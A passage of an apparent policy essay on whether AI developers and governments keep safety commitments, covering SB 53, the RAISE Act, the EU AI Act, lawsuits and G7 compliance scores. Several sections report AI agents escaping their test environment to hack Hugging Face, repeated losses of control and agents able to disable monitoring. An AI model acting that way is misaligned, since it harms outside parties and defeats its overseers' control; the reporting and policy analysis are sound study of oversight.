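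The promise's ambiguity made it hard to judge, but probably didn't cause the failure. OpenAI had the chips but also had other uses for them, including products that brought in money and users immediately. As with the Soviet biological weapons programme, the public found out about the failure from people who had left.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has explicitly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

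OpenAI's conditional promise is more honest than an unconditional one that the company would abandon under pressure, and the public announcement is a useful safeguard. But OpenAI makes all the judgements itself. Like other conditional promises, such clauses could also let one careless developer lower everyone's standards. A better clause would require a company to restore its old safeguards when the careless rival adopts comparable ones.

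### xAI's missed deadlines

By the Seoul deadline in February 2025, xAI had published only an eight-page draft of its safety framework. The draft applied only to future models that xAI wasn't yet developing, and the company said a revised version would follow within three months. xAI missed that deadline in May without comment. It published the final version on 20 August, more than three months late, and on the same day published a model card for Grok 4, a model it had released six weeks earlier.

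Inability is a poor excuse for missing the second deadline, since xAI chose the date itself. In 2024 it built one of the world's largest AI data centres in 122 days, so it could move quickly on things it cared about. Unlike Russia when it fell behind on phasing out CFCs, xAI gave no explanation and did not ask for more time.

Neglect explains the missed date at least as well as a calculated decision does, because the document took little work to produce and xAI gained little by delaying it. Neglect could continue because there was no penalty. Critics publicised the missed date and xAI eventually published the framework, so embarrassment may have had some effect, but too much else happened that summer to isolate it.

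### Looking for a costly promise kept

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed safety measures that had been expensive for Anthropic, including its support for state AI laws, strict filters against biological misuse, a delay in releasing its Mythos model, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, agrees that these steps came at a substantial cost, but he suspects that other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

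Most of these cases are decisions to make a sacrifice rather than promises to make one later. Anthropic's delay of Mythos shows that the company will hold back a valuable product when it thinks this is wise. It doesn't show that a rule would make Anthropic hold one back when its executives would rather go ahead, which is when a promise to pause is useful.

The biological filters are a better example, because the policy did require them once Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger. They made its models more expensive to run and sometimes annoyed legitimate users. But the company could still sell the model, so keeping the promise was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

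Anthropic's clash with the US Defense Department is probably the strongest case. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic kept its position and went to court. Under a simple version of the enforcement account, it should have given in, since the penalty was large and competitors were free to take the work. Its stand may have won it some loyalty from staff and customers, which would have offset part of the harm. However, the limits concerned how a customer could use a model, not whether Anthropic should build one.

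None of these cases shows a company giving up a finished model because its own framework required it. The record therefore supports only limited trust. Companies have kept some moderately burdensome promises without legal pressure, but the promise of most interest, to give up a model when the framework requires it, is still untested at OpenAI, Google and the others. Anthropic withdrew that promise before it could be tested.

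### Changing a promise and breaking it

When a company secretly breaks a promise, others keep relying on that promise. Governments may delay regulation and rivals may keep their own pledges because they wrongly believe the company is still honoring it. If the company announces the change, everyone can respond, as other states could when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Anthropic's critics could attack version 3.0 in detail because the company had published the old and new texts.

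Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They prefer dropping it openly to using the escape clause, because a company that relies on the clause has a reason to argue that its model adds little to the danger, even if it adds a lot. They are right that an honest withdrawal is better than an empty promise, but if a company can withdraw a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep, the promise describes only what the company currently intends to do.

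Requiring companies to give notice before they loosen a safety rule would help. The ABM Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol required notice of withdrawal, but Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect, after its board approves the change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Even three months' notice would give governments and customers time to react, and it would stop a company from narrowing a standard days before it has to meet it.

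The two kinds of failure also damage different kinds of trust. After a secret breach, people doubt what the company says about its conduct, and an auditor with good access can restore some of their trust. After an open revision, people may still believe the company's reports but doubt that its rules will last. Auditors can't resolve that doubt, because the company is following its current rules. It would help to give someone outside management the power to block changes, or for the company to tighten its rules again when its reason for loosening them goes away. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors if they can all show that their most capable models are safe, so it has at least described the conditions under which it would be obliged to delay.

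## Legal enforcement of AI companies' own safety rules

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest AI developers for breaking their own published safety rules. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the EU's AI Act. Regulators have also started to use older laws that ban deceiving the public. By early December 2026, this had led to investigations, lawsuits and many allegations, but no ruling yet that a developer had broken a safety commitment.

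### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law does not cover a very capable model that needed less computing.

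The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of models used inside the company. The company decides what to promise on each, so it can limit what it has to comply with by promising little. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the frameworks.

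SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. But the exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework could still be fined for not following it.

A company can loosen its framework at any time. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public may learn of a change only after the company has acted on it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, by contrast, required a party to give six months' notice before leaving.

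A regulator can also treat a broken promise as deception, even if no law required the promise. If a company tells the public that it monitors its models closely but doesn't, the statement may be illegal in the same way as a false advertisement.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long enforced companies' own privacy policies. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises. Facebook paid nothing but accepted an order not to deceive users again. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, for violating that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it may do little to enforce a voluntary promise until the company has already broken one.

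### The four laws compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law, SB 315, follow California's model, while the EU's law works differently.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Publish a framework and have compliance audited | Assess and reduce severe risks, whatever the company has promised |
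| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports required | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the code of practice) |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
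| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Small differences in wording between the California and New York laws could matter. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic. New York's amended RAISE Act, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, which leaves less room for vague answers. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and to pay the costs of the office that oversees them. That office can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York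 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Each large developer must retain an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits could repeat two mistakes from other industries. The developer picks its own auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. The auditor also checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote, much as auditors of American chemical companies checked management systems rather than emissions.

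The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they have promised to. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties, which also apply to companies that decline to sign it.

Both state legislatures weakened their bills before the laws took effect. The Assembly committee reports that, to meet opposition, California's legislature dropped SB 53's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a company at most $1 million and each later one $3 million. These cuts fit Downs's suspicion about the GATT, that the people who negotiate a rule often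 want a low penalty for breaking it.

### Whether the fines are large enough

In the punishment model, a penalty deters a violation if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. For a single fine, the expected loss is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table compares the maximum fines with three levels of revenue: the minimum for SB 53 and the approximate 2025 revenues of OpenAI and of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

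| Annual revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
| $13 billion | 40 minutes | $390 million |
| $400 billion | 79 seconds | $12 billion |

Suppose a company with $13 billion in annual revenue has a new model that would raise its revenue by 5%, but its framework requires it to hold the model back. Each week of delay costs $12.5 million in sales. If the company has a 50% chance of being fined for releasing the model anyway, one SB 53 fine has an expected cost of $500,000, less than the sales lost in a seven-hour delay. The maximum EU fine has an expected cost of $195 million, which would outweigh about 15 weeks of lost sales. These figures ignore running costs and the value of getting ahead of rivals, and a regulator would rarely impose the maximum.

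The state fines are therefore far too small to enforce a deep promise, such as one to withhold a finished model, but they could be enough for shallow ones. Publishing a risk assessment costs a company very little, so even a small fine and some bad publicity may outweigh the benefit of not publishing it.

California could also count several violations at once. SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" but doesn't define how to count violations. If a company left four required assessments out of each of three reports, the state might claim three violations or twelve.

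Older laws may cost AI companies more than newer ones. California's Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a misleading advertising case can involve a huge number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Courts can also order a company to change its practices, which could cost it more than a fine.

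### The first allegation under SB 53

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model in four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). It would assign the model a tier from one to three in each area, with certain safeguards required at each tier.

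In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this promise three times. The reports on a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older, voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

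This answer is incomplete. Under the older policy, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, so it disclosed at least one unwelcome result. But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that had worried people most since OpenAI's agents attacked another company that summer.

SB 53 also makes it hard to argue that OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI should therefore have summarised any tiers it assigned, and if it assigned none, it seems to have departed from its framework. A court might still accept that the older assessments were equivalent, but nobody has tested this yet.

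OpenAI could probably have assigned the four tiers, since it can run hundreds of safety tests. Confusion is a more plausible reason for leaving them out, because OpenAI had two overlapping policies and the staff who wrote the reports may have followed the familiar one. OpenAI may also have preferred not to publish a tier that would oblige it to add safeguards. The attorney general could help settle this by sending a letter asking for the missing tiers, which a company that had only been confused would supply quickly.

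### The gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar escapes.

None of this triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico. A "critical safety incident" under the law generally requires a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators narrowed the definition during negotiations, partly by limiting some categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

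In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

The request is consistent with a conditional commitment. After the attack, OpenAI had to improve its monitoring anyway, and a legal duty would make its competitors bear the same cost. OpenAI also proposed a fairly narrow definition that would cover an attack like the one it had just disclosed but exclude many other failures of control.

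### California's lawsuit

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Civil Code section lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs a large part of the community.

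Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

- assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it didn't;
- failed to comply with its own internal policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak;
- missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face;
- obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

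The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An admission to an investigator is stronger evidence than an accusation, but so far only the attorney general has described it, and its significance depends heavily on what counts as losing control.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. OpenAI may have been singled out for a shared problem, but that is a weak defence to a claim that it misdescribed its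 own precautions.

The two legal claims give companies different incentives. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception. Staying silent wouldn't protect a company from a nuisance claim, because that claim depends on the danger.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. That remedy is close to the one Downs and colleagues recommend, a penalty equal to the violator's gain. The amount would be hard to calculate, because little of OpenAI's profit comes from any single test. And if a company expects to escape punishment half the time, losing its profits the other half still leaves it better off than complying.

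Delay weakens the threat further. California cities and counties sued paint makers, partly on the grounds that lead paint was a public nuisance, and the companies agreed to pay $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began. If a company values money a year from now at 90% of its value today, a penalty nineteen years away matters about 14% as much as an immediate one. A company that expects the AI race to be over in five years may care even less. An early court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more than a large payment at the end of the case.

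### Other cases and investigations

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco in November. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, written by the groups' lawyers at Platkin LLP, relies only on that law and asks for a court order, not money. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand or control.

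The case probably relies on the Unfair Competition Law because only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California does not expressly do so and lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so the case may fail before a court considers whether the companies are safe.

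Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding serious risks. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and that Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The case is more about harm to users than frontier safety frameworks, but it relies on the same idea that a safety claim can be advertising.

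The FTC has also begun to investigate. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

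Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. An investigation would be the first serious test of the Commission's new powers. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act's scope. If they are right, the Act has a gap similar to the one in California's law, since both laws cover released products better than experiments that get out of control.

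### Whether companies promise less when promises are binding

If breaking a promise brings a penalty, a company can reduce its risk by keeping the promise or by promising less. The enforcement account predicts that some companies will promise less, especially where keeping the promise would be expensive.

Online privacy is a discouraging precedent. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and comply with it, the same approach SB 53 takes. Companies posted policies, but many were long and reserved the right to do almost anything with users' data. Companies also had other reasons to write such broad policies, including new ways to make money from the data.

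The clearest response among AI companies so far has been to keep separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary commitments. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI likewise kept its Preparedness Framework and added the Frontier Governance Framework.

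This probably kept Anthropic's promise to pause from becoming enforceable under SB 53. If Anthropic had submitted the Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, then for the first weeks of 2026 California could have fined it for breaking the promise. Anthropic already regarded the policy as voluntary when it dropped the promise that February, so fear of SB 53's fines is a weak explanation for the decision, and competition is a better one.

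Writing a separate framework to comply with the law may not protect a company completely. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policies fit that definition fairly well. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages those risks. No court has decided whether a company can choose which of its policies the law covers.

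OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Midas Project says the company's voluntary policy doesn't assess in the same way. The legal document's four risk areas are the four that the EU's code of practice lists for companies to examine. In this case, the law seems to have made OpenAI promise more than it did in its voluntary policy, because a regulator had specified the topics.

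Companies have been more cautious about making commitments where regulators left the content of their frameworks open. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages the risks of models used internally, but doesn't require the description to set a firm limit. This leaves room for documents like Anthropic's, which Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode sponsored SB 53, criticised for lacking binding rules.

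Companies can also avoid signing. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Mistral did so even though it had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. It may have been more willing to sign because the code was backed by a binding law, though the code also offered an easier way to show compliance.

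Legal enforcement may broaden what companies promise while discouraging their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute's July index is consistent with both effects. Companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but several also weakened their pledges to pause. The evidence that enforcement discourages demanding promises is weak, because competition was also growing and every comparable company faced new laws.

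Minimum standards would reduce companies' incentive to promise less. If the law required every developer to meet a particular security standard, a company would gain nothing by leaving it out of its framework. But legislators would have to choose standards for a technology that changes every few months, which is largely why California let companies write their own.

### Whether legal force discourages candour

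AI companies have revealed a good deal that no law required them to, including gaps in Anthropic's monitoring and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Lawyers can now use such admissions against them. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The advocacy groups' complaint begins with warnings about AI from the defendants' executives, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

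If a court enforces one company's published safety rules, a careful lawyer would probably advise other companies to publish less. Critics could then find it harder to detect failures, as they did when firms stopped reporting their emissions targets. The companies that disclose most would also face the most lawsuits, whether or not they are the most dangerous.

This worry is serious, but it is easy to overestimate how voluntary OpenAI's candour was. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret for long. The public learned of the more than 80 losses of control from the attorney general's investigation, not from OpenAI's blog. A company that chooses what to disclose may leave out the most important facts.

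SB 53 partly protects honest reporting. Companies face no penalty for reasonable statements made in good faith. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, but this also means outsiders can't read them. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents. None of these protections stops the attorney general from using a company's public admissions in a suit under a different law.

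SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, which may matter more than its fines. Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme and OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection.

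Regulators could keep companies more candid by punishing concealment more heavily than failure, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does when it reduces penalties for violations that companies report themselves. SB 53 bases the fine on the severity of the violation but doesn't guarantee a reduction for self-reporting. The maximum fine is $1 million, so even waiving it entirely would hardly affect a large developer's decision to report a violation. Leniency would matter more if the company faced one of the EU's fines, or a court order restricting how it could test its models.

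Short and Toffel's study of industrial plants suggests that companies may also comply only on paper when they are threatened with punishment but not regularly inspected. None of the three states has inspectors who regularly visit AI developers to check whether they follow their frameworks. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, enforcement of the state laws will depend mostly on company disclosures, employee reports and publicly known incidents.

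## The record of governments' AI pledges

Nobody can sue a government for ignoring what it signed at an AI summit, whereas California can sue OpenAI over its safety claims. Almost everything governments have promised each other about AI since 2023 is a political statement without legal force. The main exception, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, deals mostly with human rights and democracy, not catastrophic risks.

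### What governments promised and what they did

The table pairs each pledge with one act that would count as compliance.

| Pledge | An act that would count as compliance | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Publish a joint scientific report on AI risks | Yes, in January 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | Set up a way to monitor companies' use of its code of conduct | Yes, in February 2025 |
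| American-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Review the legality of military AI systems | Unclear, since armed forces rarely publish such reviews |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Propose thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit | No |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people | Probably, but outsiders can't check |
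| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Set up a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI | Yes, in August 2025 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Join one of its voluntary initiatives | Optional for every signatory |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Publish the "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned | Not by early December |

Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU, agreeing to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, according to Computer Weekly. An international panel of experts published an interim report in time for the Seoul summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, and the full report came out in January 2025. The governments launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024, as they had said at Seoul they would. They could produce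 the report and set up the network by paying researchers and holding meetings.

Governments found it harder to keep their promise on risk thresholds. In the Seoul ministerial statement, reproduced by the Australian government, ministers planned to identify when a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. They named two dangers: a model might help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight. The UK government announced this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". No joint proposals appeared by the deadline. In the Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments said only that they "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits.

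The ministers had promised only an ambition, so it would be hard to say they broke their word. But they named dangers without setting thresholds, and that omission seems significant. A threshold would eventually apply to a product made by one of a government's own companies, whereas naming a danger has no such consequence.

The Delhi summit left even less to check, because governments could ignore every initiative in its declaration and still comply. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

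The military pledges are shallow in a different way. The first version of the American declaration, in February 2023, said that people should control decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version other governments endorsed that November omitted this. A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the same principle. Neither government had much reason to give a machine that control, so the statement probably changed little, but the two governments did at least state the principle in the same terms.

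After the Shenzhen talks in November 2026, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for guardrails but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this, so it would be hard to accuse China of breaking a promise that only the US has described.

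### Refusing to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom rejected the Paris statement, which the EU, the African Union and 62 countries accepted (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). British officials said the text was too vague about governance and didn't address national security enough. Neither government broke a promise by refusing, though critics treated the refusals as a retreat from safety, and perhaps they were. China took part in the Seoul talks but didn't sign the ministerial statement, so it can't have violated the plan to propose thresholds.

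At a summit on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of principles for using AI in war. The United States and China declined, although the United States had endorsed the documents from the two earlier summits in the series.

A country's refusal to sign an AI pledge isn't counted as a violation, just as Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol wasn't. A high compliance rate among signatories is therefore weak evidence that the most important countries are restraining themselves.

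### High scores for G7 promises

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has graded the G7 governments' summit promises since 1996. Its analysts choose about 20 commitments from each summit and search public sources for what each member did about them. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for failure or contrary action. To convert the average to a percentage, they add one and divide by two, so a government that partly kept every promise would get 50%.

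Kirton, who works with the group that grades G7 commitments, reports that members' compliance averages 92% on AI, against 78% across all subjects. He infers that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. But the 92% is based on only four of the 57 AI commitments that the group counts up to 2024. Its analysts have since graded three more.

| Summit | What the members promised | Compliance |
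|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for people whose jobs may change | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | "Continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around a "human centric approach" | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | One of six promises on AI governance | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% |
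| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

Average compliance across all seven pledges is 91%. Only the Hiroshima pledge has much to do with the safety of frontier models, and several of the others are promises to promote AI. A G7 government could hardly have failed to "continue to explore ways" to work on AI in 2019. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) has an even clearer example. All 20 members, including Russia and China, scored 100% on their leaders' promise to promote "further discussions on international governance for AI".

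Average compliance also depends on which promises are counted. Scott's *G7 France* reports average compliance of 74% for 22 commitments on digital technology as a whole, slightly below the average for all subjects.

Scores on other subjects in the same year mostly fit the suspicion that shallow promises get high scores. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of that summit's 148 commitments. The lowest score, 31%, went to one of the leaders' most specific promises, which was to produce a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. Promises to "promote" investment in quantum technology and to "continue to work with" developing countries on infrastructure both scored 100%. The pattern isn't perfect, since a vague promise to foster a common understanding of how governments persecute exiles scored only 56%. Still,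 governments find it easier to keep promoting something than to deliver a document that others can read.

The American scores support the same conclusion. The United States changed presidents between the G7 Research Group's interim and final reports on the 2024 summit, and its average score across all subjects fell from 95% to 75%. Yet the group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) still gave it full marks for the promise on AI at work. Some of the credit may be for what the Biden administration did in its last months. But if the United States could still get full marks after such a large change of policy, the promise probably didn't require much.

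At Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). This pledge will be a better test of compliance than earlier ones because, to keep it, the United States would have to give other governments unflattering findings about American companies' models.

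### Who reports under the Hiroshima process

The G7 governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, describes the code as high-level principles rather than specific requirements. The G7 then asked the OECD to monitor how companies apply the code. Companies write reports on how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the reports.

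Thirteen companies had agreed to take part when the scheme opened in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Six were American, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and seven were Japanese. None was European, although four of the G7's seven countries are in Europe. Meta and xAI were not on the list. By May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a non-profit that follows AI policy. Twenty had responded to the pilot two years earlier.

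The governments kept their promise by creating the scheme. Its effect is less clear, because the companies report on themselves and the OECD counts academic institutions and independent experts as participants alongside major developers. The OECD (2026) launched a second version that May to attract small and medium-sized firms. This should increase the number of reports without reaching more of the developers whose models could do severe harm.

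### Lack of means or change of mind

Some pledges seem to have fallen short because governments lacked the capacity to carry them out. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. Politico reported that by the following April, most of them had not given the British safety institute that access. The institute had no legal power to demand it. The American institute had the same problem and much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for its first year, while the British institute had started with £100 million. The managerial remedy would be to give such institutes staff, money and legal authority.

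But a rich government chooses how much capacity its institute has, and the United States is strong enough to enforce a safety threshold when it wants to. Bitter reports that on 12 June 2026, a few days before the Evian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice.

Other failures followed elections. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and his administration later renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in both the United States and China also seem to have backed away from stricter proposals because each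 country feared falling behind the other.

The G7's promises suggest that rivalry and money matter more. Kirton counts 24 commitments on AI at the 2018 summit, 21 of which dealt with risks. In 2025 there were 47, and only eight recognised any risk. Canada hosted both summits and Trump agreed to both sets of promises, so a change of president can't explain the difference. By 2025, AI had become far more valuable commercially and militarily. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) criticised that year's discussions for mostly leaving out the governance of the leading models.

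Governments have behaved rather like the AI companies. They have seldom broken a clear promise about AI, partly because they have made few, and when restraint became less attractive, they began to make different promises.

### What a deeper agreement would limit

A deep agreement would require governments to stop their own developers from building some kinds of AI. Most proposals do this by limiting the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but inspectors can count the chips that provide it. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* differ widely on where to set the limit, with lowest thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

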